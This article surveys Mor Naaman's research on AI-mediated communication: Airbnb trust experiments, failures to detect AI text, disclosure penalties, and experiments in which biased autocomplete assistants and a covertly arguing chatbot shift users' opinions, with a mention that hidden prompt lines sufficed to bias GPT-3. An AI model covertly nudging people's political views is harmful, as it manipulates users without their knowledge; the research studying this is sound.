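# Mor Naaman's public warnings about AI's influence on opinion, trust and democracy

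## Who Mor Naaman is and what the warnings are about

Mor Naaman is a computer scientist and professor of information science at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City, where he leads a research group on technology, media and democracy. Since 2019 he has warned in public about AI that helps people write to one another. He fears that it could weaken trust, because readers can no longer tell how much of a message came from its sender. He also thinks that a writing tool with a political slant can shift its users' opinions without their noticing. His third worry is that people who all write with similar tools may come to sound, and perhaps think, alike. This worry bears most directly on democratic debate, which depends on people contributing different views.

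Naaman came to the subject from research on social media. According to Tech Policy Press' *Mor Naaman*, a contributor biography, he earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, led a team at Yahoo! Research Berkeley and taught at Rutgers University before moving to Cornell; he also played professional basketball for Hapoel Tel Aviv. He now holds a named chair at Cornell Tech and is its associate dean for faculty affairs. He earlier studied how people tag content on social networking sites and how they use Twitter to keep up with each other, according to the biography beside his Bluesky profile. His group uses methods including machine learning, online experiments and qualitative research. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Mor Naaman* lists grants from Microsoft and Google, both of which build AI suggestions into writing programs.

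### What AI-mediated communication is

Naaman and his colleagues call their subject AI-mediated communication. In *My AI must have been broken*, the slides of a 2023 talk, Naaman traces it to about 2017, when Xiao Ma led a study of how Airbnb hosts describe themselves and how this affects how trustworthy they seem. He defined the term in a 2020 paper, *AI-Mediated Communication*, with Jeffrey Hancock, a communication researcher at Stanford, and Karen Levy, an information scientist at Cornell. The paper credits Ma with the phrase and uses it for communication between people in which a computational agent acts on behalf of one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve that person's communication goals.

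The most important part of this definition is that there must be people at both ends. Hancock and colleagues leave out someone asking Siri or Alexa for the weather, because the machine represents nobody else. They include a candidate for office who sends out a bot to talk with thousands of voters, because the bot stands in for a person. They also exclude the algorithms that rank posts in a news feed. These affect what people read from each other, but a definition wide enough to include them would, in their view, be too large to guide research. Whether ChatGPT is included depends on how it is used. Having it draft a letter to the landlord counts, but asking it for a recipe doesn't.

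Suppose a colleague emails to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move to Friday. Under the message, the mail program shows three buttons: "Sounds great!", "Friday works for me" and "Sure, no problem". These are smart replies, short ready-made answers that the recipient can send with a tap. If the recipient starts typing "Thanks for asking, but" instead, pale text may appear after the cursor, such as "I already have plans on Friday". This is an autocomplete suggestion, a proposed continuation that they can accept, ignore or reject. A tool that offers words, sentences or whole messages like this is called a writing assistant.

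Most current assistants run on a large language model. In a paper on writing with such models, Jakesch, Bhat, Buschek, Zalmanson and Naaman (2023) describe how a model generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from the words before it. Its predictions depend on the text its developers trained it on and any instructions they have given it, and either can introduce a slant. Some slants are accidents of the training text, but a developer, or anyone else who controls the instructions, can also add one on purpose.

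Two details of the email matter for Naaman's later warnings. First, the colleague who receives "Sounds great!" does not know where the words came from. Hancock and colleagues observed that senders and software commonly don't disclose AI's part in a message, and that the recipient presumably takes the words to be the sender's own. Second, all three suggested replies are ways of saying yes. Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung had earlier found that smart replies were overly positive, and Hancock and colleagues argued that such options prime the writer's choice of words even when the writer picks none of them. They added that, at Gmail's scale, this influence might spread to people who never use the feature. This was conjecture in 2020, and they wrote that "we know little" about the effect on language.

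Hancock and colleagues sort the possible cases along five dimensions:

- how much the AI changes, from a corrected spelling to a whole new message
- the medium, such as text, audio or video
- the goal it works towards, for example making the sender seem attractive, trustworthy or dominant
- how far it acts without supervision
- whether it serves the sender or the receiver, who might want software that flags a possible lie

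The email is near the mild end of this range because it is text, the suggestions are short, and the writer approves every word. Most of Naaman's public warnings are about tools like this, which is partly why the warnings are surprising. They do not depend on deepfakes or on software that sends messages by itself.

### Who gains and who may pay

Naaman described who is affected in a guest talk to an MIT Media Lab course on large language models in spring 2023. The course schedule lists the talk for 22 March. The posted slides are undated, but one lists CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers, as "next week", and that year's conference opened on 23 April. The slides are therefore probably a mid-April version and may differ in places from what the students saw.

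Near the end, Naaman shows three circles labelled user, receiver and society. The user gains efficiency, while receivers get "unreliable signals" and have less reason to trust what they read. Under society he lists changes in language, a loss of trust, and shifts in content and opinion. In the email example, the person who taps "Sounds great!" saves perhaps half a minute. The colleague can learn less from a quick, warm answer than when somebody had to bother to write it. If enough people answer this way, the change also affects people who have never used the button.

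Economists would call this an externality, a harm to people other than the one making the choice. On Naaman's account, users who judge a writing assistant by how well it serves them have little reason to notice the harm, let alone prevent it. That helps explain why the same slides next cover design rules, bias monitoring and regulation, and place little emphasis on advice to individual users.

The circles in this scheme overlap. Naaman places shifts of opinion in the outer circle, but opinions shift in individuals first, and by his own account that individual is usually the user. The person who saves the half-minute may therefore be harmed too. The slides list kinds of effect without weighing the time saved against the trust lost. Some effects on receivers are good. Hancock and colleagues mention machine translation, which lets people talk who otherwise could not. They also suggest that signals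 of trustworthiness supplied by AI might offset the stereotypes that keep strangers from dealing with each other online.

### How the concern grew

Naaman's first warning was about trust. In the abstract of an October 2019 talk at the University of Washington, Naaman (2019) discussed AI-mediated communication, which he placed in a "near-future", and the separate problem of whether people believe the news they see online. He concluded that, together, the findings "point to a bleak future of trust in our society".

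Three years later, Naaman (2022) wrote of the present rather than the near future, saying that "we increasingly live in a world" where AI augments human communication. The line comes from *My AI Must Have Been Broken*, the abstract of a talk at Princeton on 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The list of effects had grown to include a drift towards positive language, the sense of owning one's messages, and who gets the blame when a conversation goes badly. The abstract calls for new approaches to developing and regulating the technology but does not mention opinions.

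Opinions entered Naaman's warnings in 2023, with the experiments that Maurice Jakesch presented at CHI. In the MIT slides, Naaman still wrote that AI-mediated communication is "poised to shift our language and maybe even opinions". He dropped the "maybe" in *My AI must have been broken* (Naaman, 2023), a talk planned for that October at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, which the hosts postponed. He reused most of the Princeton abstract but now reported that AI can shift "not only what we write, but even our expressed opinions".

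In 2025 the focus broadened from individuals to groups. *From Auto Complete to Auto-Everything* (UC San Diego Design Lab, 2025), the announcement of a January talk, adds that the effects fall unequally on different demographic groups. In June, back at Ben-Gurion, Naaman promised in *Understanding the Impact of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) to cover online and other communities, and "our society and culture as a whole". That abstract opens with the broadest claim in any of these abstracts, that generative AI and large language models "are going to change all human communications".

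The newest element of the warnings is how likely Naaman thinks it is that somebody will build bias into AI writing tools on purpose. In May 2023, the Cornell press release *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reported the researchers' concern about biases in such tools, "whether intentional or unintentional", and noted that some organisations already planned a more conservative alternative to ChatGPT. When a second and larger set of opinion experiments appeared in March 2026, Naaman called deliberate bias "a very plausible scenario", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

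The 2020 paper already contains nearly all of these warnings. Hancock and colleagues warned that, in the worst case, AI could make almost all online communication unreliable and leave people trusting only what they hear face to face. They also said that AI-generated text might shape "human language and thought", and that it might "further balkanize or homogenize language", leaving both of these opposite outcomes open. The later dates mostly mark when an experiment let Naaman speak more firmly about a worry he already had, and he kept his earlier worries as he added new ones.

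### Whose words these are

Naaman's warnings are scattered over talk abstracts, slides, press releases, interviews and social media posts, which deserve different weight. Abstracts are written in advance to advertise a talk, and Naaman reuses his. According to the 2022 Princeton abstract, the group had been documenting these effects "over the last three years". The figure is six years in the 2023 Ben-Gurion abstract and still six in the January 2025 San Diego announcement. The San Diego text also refers to Naaman in the third person, so an organiser may have written or edited it. It is therefore safer to rely on which topics an abstract includes than on a particular adjective. Slides need caution too, because a five-word phrase may have come with a minute of spoken qualification.

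News coverage can make one remark look like several. Scientific American credits at least one of its Naaman quotations to "a statement", meaning prepared text that any outlet could print. Interviews give more of his reasoning, though reporters paraphrase. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* (2026), a magazine piece for young readers, quotes the phrase "the subtlest of manipulations" but paraphrases the stronger claim that AI makes people's thoughts less unique. It also reports that Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine". His Bluesky profile carries the usual notice that the opinions are his own, which separates his posts there from anything his co-authors or Cornell have agreed to.

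The research is also more collaborative than the headlines suggest. Jakesch, then a doctoral student at Cornell, led the 2019 work on trust and the 2023 experiments on opinion. Sterling Williams-Ceci led the experiments published in 2026, Travis Lloyd the studies of online communities, and Dhruv Agarwal the study of homogenization, the loss of differences between people's writing when they use similar AI systems. Naaman is a co-author on all of these and often the one journalists call. In the 2023 press release, Waldron quotes Naaman's complaint that "we're rushing to implement these AI models in all walks of life". Waldron attributes to Jakesch the advice to take more care over how people govern the "values, priorities and opinions built into" the models, and to "the researchers" the call for public discussion of misuse and regulation.

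## Trust between people, and whether disclosure protects it

In an October 2019 talk, Naaman forecast a "bleak future of trust". His premise was that trust enables society to function, from dealings between two people up to democracy. The part of the talk about AI-mediated communication relied on a single study of how people judge an Airbnb host when they think a machine wrote the host's profile.

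### The Airbnb experiments

Airbnb hosts use their profiles to introduce themselves to strangers who may sleep in their home. Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues (2019) ran three online experiments that tested whether readers trust a host less when they believe AI wrote the profile. Real hosts had written every profile, and the researchers varied only what they told participants about who wrote them. Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether the host kept a clean and safe home, would care about their needs, and would not harm or cheat them. The average of these ratings was the host's trust score.

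In the first experiment, one group believed that the hosts had written all ten profiles. The other group watched a ten-second demonstration of an invented AI system and believed that the system had written all ten. Both groups gave the hosts an average score of 66.6.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. This time, the more strongly participants suspected AI, the less they trusted the host. This doesn't prove that suspicion causes distrust, because disliking a host may have led readers to suspect that AI wrote the profile. For the third experiment, the researchers therefore chose 30 profiles in advance, half of which other readers had found machine-like and half human-like, and assigned participants to groups at random. Naaman's slides show three of these groups. The paper has a fourth, whose members had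 to guess who wrote each profile before they rated the host. The average scores below are calculated from the paper's regression results.

| What participants believed | Human-like profiles | Machine-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| AI wrote some, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| AI wrote some, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| AI wrote some, participants guess which | 69.4 | 66.2 |

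Participants slightly preferred the machine-like profiles when they thought people had written all of them, but this preference reversed when they believed AI had written some. The researchers named this the Replicant effect, after the androids that pass for people in the film *Blade Runner*.

The effect is smaller than the word "bleak" suggests. Machine-like profiles lost about three points relative to human-like ones without labels and a little over four with them, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 17. The loss without labels was statistically significant only in the analysis that accounted for differences in how trusting participants were. The experiments measured opinions of hosts, not whether anyone would refuse to book. Naaman stated the finding more strongly on a 2023 slide, writing that "a mere suspicion results in distrust", and listed later studies that found similar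 effects in dating profiles and emails.

Disclosure did not protect trust in this case, as hosts with labelled profiles lost more of it than hosts whom readers could only suspect of using AI. The researchers had considered that people might distrust a profile because they cannot tell who wrote it, in which case a label should have reassured them. They suggest that a mixture of sources draws attention to authorship, and that a label draws still more.

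The first experiment suggests that if every host used AI, readers might trust hosts about as much as they did before, and the bleak period would be temporary. That would be a poor recovery, though, if the profiles also told readers less about the host. The rental trade seems to be somewhere between no AI use and universal use. According to TechSpot's *Your Airbnb host might actually be AI*, Hostaway claims that more than 70% of vacation rental managers have adopted AI in some form. Hostaway sells AI software to those managers, so the figure needs some caution.

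### Whom readers suspect

The Replicant effect lowers trust in anyone readers suspect of using AI, so it matters whether they suspect the right people. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested this with about 4,600 participants in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. In the main experiments, people read self-descriptions from Airbnb, a dating site and a marketplace for freelancers. Real users had written half, and GPT-2 or GPT-3, language models that predate ChatGPT, had generated the rest. Participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, about as well as by guessing. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no difference, nor did telling others after each answer whether they were right.

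Participants agreed with each other more often than chance would explain, so they shared the same wrong ideas. They took talk of family and the use of "I" as signs of a human author, although both were equally common in the AI text. They took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, but both were more common in human writing. Grammatical mistakes also made them slightly more likely to suspect AI, although the models made fewer mistakes than people did. The researchers then used these habits to select AI-generated profiles that they expected to seem especially human. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

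These results come from models that are now several generations old. When the researchers asked other people to mark text as nonsensical or repetitive, those marks were enough to identify the source 58.8% of the time. But those are the faults that later models have most obviously shed, so they are probably no more useful to readers as clues now than they were then.

AI-detection software has a mixed record. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, review later studies in which commercial detectors did no better than chance, or wrongly flagged the work of people writing in a second language. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Researchers have had more success with particular kinds of writing, such as news articles, peer reviews and scientific abstracts, but some of that work estimates how much AI text a large collection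 contains, which doesn't help someone judge a single email. Lloyd and colleagues also note that people are more likely to suspect some social groups of using AI than others. Someone who never uses AI can therefore lose others' trust through the Replicant effect.

### When AI help does not reduce trust

Naaman also co-wrote a study that complicates the warning, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023). In it, 219 pairs of strangers discussed a policy question in a messaging app. The researchers randomly assigned who could use Google's smart replies, and nobody could see whether a message they received was one. Random assignment let the researchers separate the effect of the replies from the traits of people who like using them. The more smart replies someone used, the more cooperative their partner found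 them, and the closer the partner felt to them.

By contrast, participants who thought their partner was using many smart replies rated that partner as less cooperative and more domineering, regardless of how many the partner had actually used. Their guesses were only weakly related to actual use. As in the second Airbnb experiment, the direction of cause is uncertain, because an unfriendly partner may seem more like a machine. Together, the results suggest that AI made these conversations friendlier as long as nobody noticed it. This is a problem for disclosure, which would reveal the AI use that partners held against each other.

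Ratings of trust may also exaggerate AI's effect on how people act. *Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* reports two online studies in which 1,637 participants played a trust game for money. One player decides how much to give another, who can return some or keep it all, so the amount given measures trust. Some participants first wrote a message to win the other player's trust, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant had little or no effect on trust, even when the recipient knew about it, but it saved the writers time, so those who used it earned more trust per minute of writing. This is the most direct evidence against Naaman's early warning, although a single game between strangers cannot show what happens when people receive such messages every day for years.

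The most recent experiments extend the question to video. In *Through the Looking-Glass* (2026), Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch showed 2,000 people short clips of speakers lying or telling the truth about someone they knew. The clips were original recordings, versions with smoothed skin and a virtual background, or versions in which an animated avatar replaced the speaker. Some participants saw only one kind of clip, and others saw a mix of all three.

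Avatars lowered trust only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, when everyone on screen had one. In the mixed setting, trust fell from 0.50 to 0.42, and even retouched speakers were trusted slightly less. This repeats the Replicant pattern in a different medium, with participants who had plenty of experience with AI by August 2025. However, participants believed the avatars' statements as often as anyone else's and were no worse at spotting lies, which they did only slightly better than chance in every condition. Navajas Fernández and colleagues conclude that people can believe a speaker without trusting them. If so, AI may make people warier of each other without making them harder to fool or quicker to judge that someone is lying.

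### Reddit's moderators

Experiments with strangers leave out what happens in a group whose members meet again and again. Reddit consists of thousands of such groups, called subreddits, which set many of their own rules and rely on volunteer moderators to enforce them. In the summer of 2023, Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators, all from communities that restricted AI-generated content. Their objections fell into three groups:

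- **Quality.** Nine moderators found AI posts badly written, inaccurate or off-topic. A moderator of r/AskHistorians worried about answers that look well researched but cite sources that don't exist.
- **Social life.** Ten thought AI defeated the purpose of a place where people come to talk to people. On r/changemyview, members try to change each other's minds, which is pointless if ChatGPT supplied the opinion.
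- **Governance.** Eight had seen malicious uses, such as floods of spam or fake accounts that used AI comments to build up a reputation and then push a political story.

Suspicion itself caused some of the damage. A moderator of a political subreddit reported that members had begun accusing each other of posting AI text, which the moderator considered uncivil. Checking for AI text is also much slower than generating it, since a user can paste in a long answer within seconds and a volunteer must then read all of it and decide whether to risk banning an innocent person.

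Naaman has warned that such communities "will fail under the pressure of AI". The interviews do not establish that, and Lloyd and colleagues make a milder forecast, that communities "may struggle to function" without new ways to prove authenticity. They chose communities that were already worried about AI, and say that the sample does not represent Reddit as a whole. Seven of the moderators thought that AI posts had become rarer since their community adopted rules, and a moderator of r/CryptoCurrency said that the problem had calmed down since early 2023. But moderators can only count the posts they catch, and they were dealing with the models of 2023. Two years later, Reddit's chief executive described unwanted AI content as the worry that users and moderators raised most often.

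### The cost of an honest label

The slides of Naaman's 2023 talk list possible remedies. Transparency and disclosure come first under the heading of design, and the list also includes tools "to signal effort, enable trust". The next slide describes detection as "(mostly) futile". Disclosure here means telling readers that AI helped with a message, not warning writers that their assistant is biased. The idea dates back to the Airbnb study. Cornell's press release, *AI-generated profiles?* (Dipietro, 2019), reported Jakesch's suggestion that companies could put an emblem on all text that AI produces.

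People say they want disclosure. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports a UK survey in which participants rated the open use of AI communication tools at 3.4 out of 5 for acceptability and secret use at 2.7. Those participants saw both options. In a US survey where each person saw only one, the gap was only about three points out of 100 and was not clearly significant. The wish for openness seems real but easy to forget when nobody mentions the alternative.

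Readers usually think less of senders who disclose AI use. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosure consistently reduced trust in people and organisations, though less so among readers who liked AI. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises related evidence that recipients take disclosed AI use as a sign of low effort and insincerity. One participant in the Airbnb experiments similarly wondered what else a host who used AI would "be lazy about".

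An employer may think less of a job applicant who wrote her own cover letter but says she had AI correct the grammar. If she keeps quiet, the employer probably can't tell. A less scrupulous applicant who had AI write the whole letter has even more reason to stay silent. Voluntary disclosure therefore penalizes the people who least deserve it, and over time they learn to stop disclosing. Something like this happened on r/CryptoCurrency, which at first allowed partly AI-written posts if the author disclosed it. According to its moderator, many people didn't, quality fell, and the community banned AI text altogether.

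A compulsory label, which some lawmakers favour, would remove the honest sender's disadvantage only if someone could catch senders who don't comply. That requires detection, which Naaman considers mostly futile, so one item on his list undermines another.

However, the penalty is not always unfair. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) examined how a label affects readers' reasoning. In the first of two studies, which had 399 participants in total, readers rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to send a message, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the warm person's rating by the sum of both ratings. If a reader gives an apology 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the score is 8/(8+2), or 0.8, which makes the apology good evidence of warmth. A score of 0.5 would mean that the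 apology is no evidence either way.

Adding the words "parts of this message were written with the help of AI" made apologies less convincing signs of warmth, and messages blaming the reader less convincing signs of coldness. In the second study, labels made people who apologised or said thanks seem less warm, but not people who bragged or blamed. On this account, readers discount the message because it reveals less about the sender, not because they see AI use as a mark of bad character. That is reasonable if AI really did write the apology. These situations were imagined, and readers might respond differently to an apology from an actual friend. Still, the finding narrows the complaint that labels are unfair to cases where readers discount a message by more than the AI contributed.

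A plain "AI-assisted" label invites that mistake, because it covers both correcting punctuation and inventing a childhood. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) recommends saying what the AI was used for, and argues that readers may be more sympathetic to someone who used it to write correctly in a foreign language. This seems fairer to the job applicant, but it requires people to write more and be more honest, and few people will write a note about every autocorrected text. Jakesch and colleagues made a similar objection in their detection study, and added that people largely ignore standard notices.

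Their alternative was to give AI systems an "accent", a way of writing that readers would recognise as AI without being told. That could suit a customer service bot, but would suit a writing assistant much less well, since people use one to sound like themselves at their best and would switch to a tool without the accent. An accent would also label the text as AI-written, so it would presumably bring the same penalty.

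### Showing effort

If readers judge AI-assisted messages more harshly because they suspect laziness, it might help to show them the human effort involved. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* found that negative reactions to disclosure were much milder when readers could still perceive real human effort. This supports the less familiar remedy on Naaman's slide, tools to signal effort.

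Lloyd and colleagues discuss tools that could help, such as a platform display of how long someone spent editing a post. Some communities have devised their own checks, such as asking members for a photograph of themselves holding a sheet of paper with today's date. These methods work only while they are harder to fake than to do honestly, and the photograph is less reliable now that AI can generate convincing images. Editing time can also be faked by a program that types slowly.

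Effort signals have one advantage over labels, in that honest senders gain by using them. Someone who spent an hour writing a letter in their second language, which a detector might wrongly flag as AI-written, could show the work they put in. But they would have to let the platform record them as they write.

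## Writing assistants that change opinions unnoticed, and whether warnings help

Naaman's second warning is that a biased AI writing assistant may shift the writer's opinions. In the 2023 press release by Waldron, he explained why writers would be unlikely to notice: "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded." He said it feels to writers like expressing their own thoughts with some help.

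Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, named this kind of influence latent persuasion. They compared it to a nudge, such as a pre-ticked box on a form, which changes what people do by making one choice more convenient. A biased assistant similarly makes some opinions more convenient to express. Its influence can be harder to notice than a ticked box, because users and even developers may not know which opinions a language model favours.

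### The 2023 experiment

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post on a mock Reddit page that asked whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of about 500. One group wrote without help, one had an assistant set up to argue that social media is good, and one had an assistant set up to argue that it is bad. When a participant stopped typing for about a second and a half, the assistant began to spell out a continuation, which the participant could accept word by word with the tab key.

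To bias the assistant, the software added a hidden instruction to the participant's text before sending it to GPT-3. When a participant argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3 tended to produce text supporting that side, so the researchers inserted another instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Biasing the assistant therefore took only a couple of lines of plain English. But GPT-3's tendency to match the writer's position suggests that an accidental slant would have a weaker effect than the one in the experiment.

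Independent judges rated the opinion in each sentence of the posts. Participants with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the assistant's side. Their answers to a later survey also shifted. Of those whose assistant had argued for social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. In standard deviations, which allow comparisons between different scales, the assistants shifted the writing by about 0.5 and the survey answers by about 0.2, so people seem to have adopted only part of the opinion they had expressed.

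The effect on the writing was largest among people who rushed, so some of it can be explained by paid participants pressing tab to finish sooner. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post still shifted about half as much as the fastest writers.

Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with their assistant, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% believed it had influenced their argument. The researchers estimated who disagreed by asking participants afterwards what they used to think, which is a weak measure because the assistant may have changed how they remembered their earlier views.

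The experiment covered one topic, chosen partly because few people have entrenched views on it, but Waldron reports that the team found the same effect with a second topic. Jakesch and colleagues also claimed less harm to their participants than the headlines suggested. Discussing the experiment's ethics, they called the shift "likely transient, inconsequential" and no greater than what people ordinarily experience from advertising. They worried instead that millions of people might use the same model regularly.

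### The 2026 experiments

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and four colleagues published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

A participant in the second experiment whose topic is the death penalty has answered a survey weeks earlier, so the researchers know her initial view. She opens what looks like an ordinary word processor and reads the question "Should the death penalty be illegal?" In an example printed in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, she types "In my view," and the assistant suggests that it "should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment". She can accept this or keep typing, and more suggestions appear as she writes. Afterwards she rates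 her view from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 meaning "not sure".

The first experiment had a simpler design. Its 1,485 participants all wrote about standardized testing in education, and the assistant's suggestions favoured it. Those who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. An average shift of half a point would result if half the people moved one step along the scale.

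Another group in this experiment read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and received no suggestions. Their opinions shifted less, so the arguments alone cannot explain the whole effect. People may skim a list but read a sentence that appears where they are about to type. If that explains the difference, autocomplete would still be a more effective way to deliver the same arguments.

Roughly 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes also shifted. These people chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may differ from the unaided group in other ways. However, in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who refused started out further from the assistant's position, which would tend to make any shift look smaller.

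The second experiment, with 1,097 participants, addressed a weakness of the earlier work by measuring opinions both before and after the writing task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the assistant leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The views of people who used it moved towards its position, while the views of those who wrote alone did not move. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News.

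The researchers also tested bias warnings. They told some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and others immediately after it. Neither warning worked, and Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped." Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the advance warning to work, because similar messages help people resist misinformation.

Science News compares these warnings to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but Naaman describes a more direct warning, that the AI "is going to be (or was) biased". It is more worrying for a direct warning to fail. The warnings may still have helped a little, since an experiment with 1,097 people split between several groups could miss a small benefit. Williams-Ceci also put the result more cautiously, saying that the warnings "didn't reliably reduce" the influence.

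### How writing could change the writer's mind

The experiments show that opinions shifted but not why. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. In cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their words and beliefs conflict, so they adjust the belief they report to match what they wrote. Under self-perception theory, people work out what they think partly by observing what they do, so someone who has just written three sentences against the death penalty may conclude, without feeling any discomfort, that they oppose it. In biased scanning, the assistant's arguments are easier to recall than the opposing ones when people give their opinion in the survey.

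For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, including Naaman, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant. Each watched a replay of their session and described what they had been thinking. Many had stopped to plan a sentence, but a suggestion appeared before they had finished planning. They then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought. One participant had intended to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

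These writers felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. When they edited a suggestion, they often kept its main point and added examples from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues connect this to research on self-persuasion, which finds that people are more influenced by arguments they develop themselves than by arguments from someone else.

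Rejected suggestions could still influence what people wrote. Two participants disagreed with their assistant and wrote counterarguments, so its suggestions still determined their subject. To look for this pattern in a larger group, Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, roughly quadrupled the odds that a participant's post would mention it. When the researchers counted only words that participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 65% higher.

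Some of this association probably reflects writers' influence on the assistant, because it continues their text and will suggest more about addiction to someone already writing about it. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable. Participants with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than those with no assistant.

This helps explain how people who accepted no suggestions could still change their minds, since their own sentences may have followed the assistant's agenda. It doesn't settle which explanation is right. Biased scanning accounts most easily for these people, because it only requires them to have read the arguments. Dissonance and self-perception fit better with the weaker effect of the list, because both depend on what people write. All three could also explain why warnings failed, since learning that an assistant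 is biased doesn't erase its arguments from memory or change what the person has already written.

The same sessions suggest that writers gained little efficiency, the benefit that Naaman's 2023 slides list for users. On average, participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5%, or some 20 seconds, sooner, because they spent much of the time reading suggestions. Lopez similarly complains in *My promise to you*, a *Los Angeles Times* column from March 2026, that reading his email program's three suggested replies takes him longer than writing his own would.

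### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

None of these experiments shows how long the change of opinion lasts. Waldron reported in 2023 that the team was investigating this, and Dolan still listed it as unknown three years later. Research on chatbots offers a rough comparison. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on people's opinions about British politics remained a month after they talked to it. If autocomplete's effect faded at the same rate, a shift of half a point would shrink to about a fifth of a point in a month. But people may remember arguing a question through with a chatbot better than writing one short essay.

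The strongest evidence against the warning comes from a field experiment that followed people over time instead of testing them in a single session. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but finished with one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

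Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because they put people into persuasive conversations that chatbots cannot force on users in ordinary life.

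Jakesch and colleagues had argued that their one-off experiment might underestimate the effect of real assistants because people use those regularly. But in the field experiment, eight weeks of repeated use had about a sixth of the effect that their assistant had on survey answers in one sitting. This seriously challenges the assumption that hidden influence must accumulate.

A chatbot, though, puts its argument in its own reply, where the user can disagree with it or skip it. Autocomplete offers the argument as the rest of the user's sentence, so the user has to deal with it to continue. The covert chatbot could also argue only when its subject came up, which may not happen often when people want recipes or help with work emails. An assistant that favours one side of many issues could try to influence people whenever they wrote about any of them. The small effect might therefore mean that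 covert argument is weak, or that people rarely encountered it.

However, the objection from Velez and colleagues also applies to the autocomplete experiments. Williams-Ceci's participants wrote about fracking because the researchers asked them to. Most people probably don't write essays on fracking very often, and an assistant cannot influence an opinion that its user never writes about. Her experiments show what a biased assistant can do when someone writes about a political question, while the field experiment shows how little covert persuasion by a chatbot achieved in more ordinary use. To find out whether Naaman's warning holds outside the laboratory, researchers would need to give people a biased writing assistant for their everyday emails and posts, then measure their opinions months later.

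### Safeguards for writers

Bias warnings work better against chatbots than they did against autocomplete. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28%. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a much gentler approach also gave some protection.

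Even the strongest warning left most of the persuasion intact. ChatGPT had been instructed to stay truthful while correcting a misconception, so the warning also made people more resistant to accurate information. A warning on every assistant, slanted or not, could have the same effect.

Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether warnings need to appear beside biased suggestions as people write. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which tested warnings in classification tasks, offers some support. In one experiment, a general warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone, but it did not stop them from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping. A warning beside each biased suggestion might work better, but the software would first have to recognise the bias.

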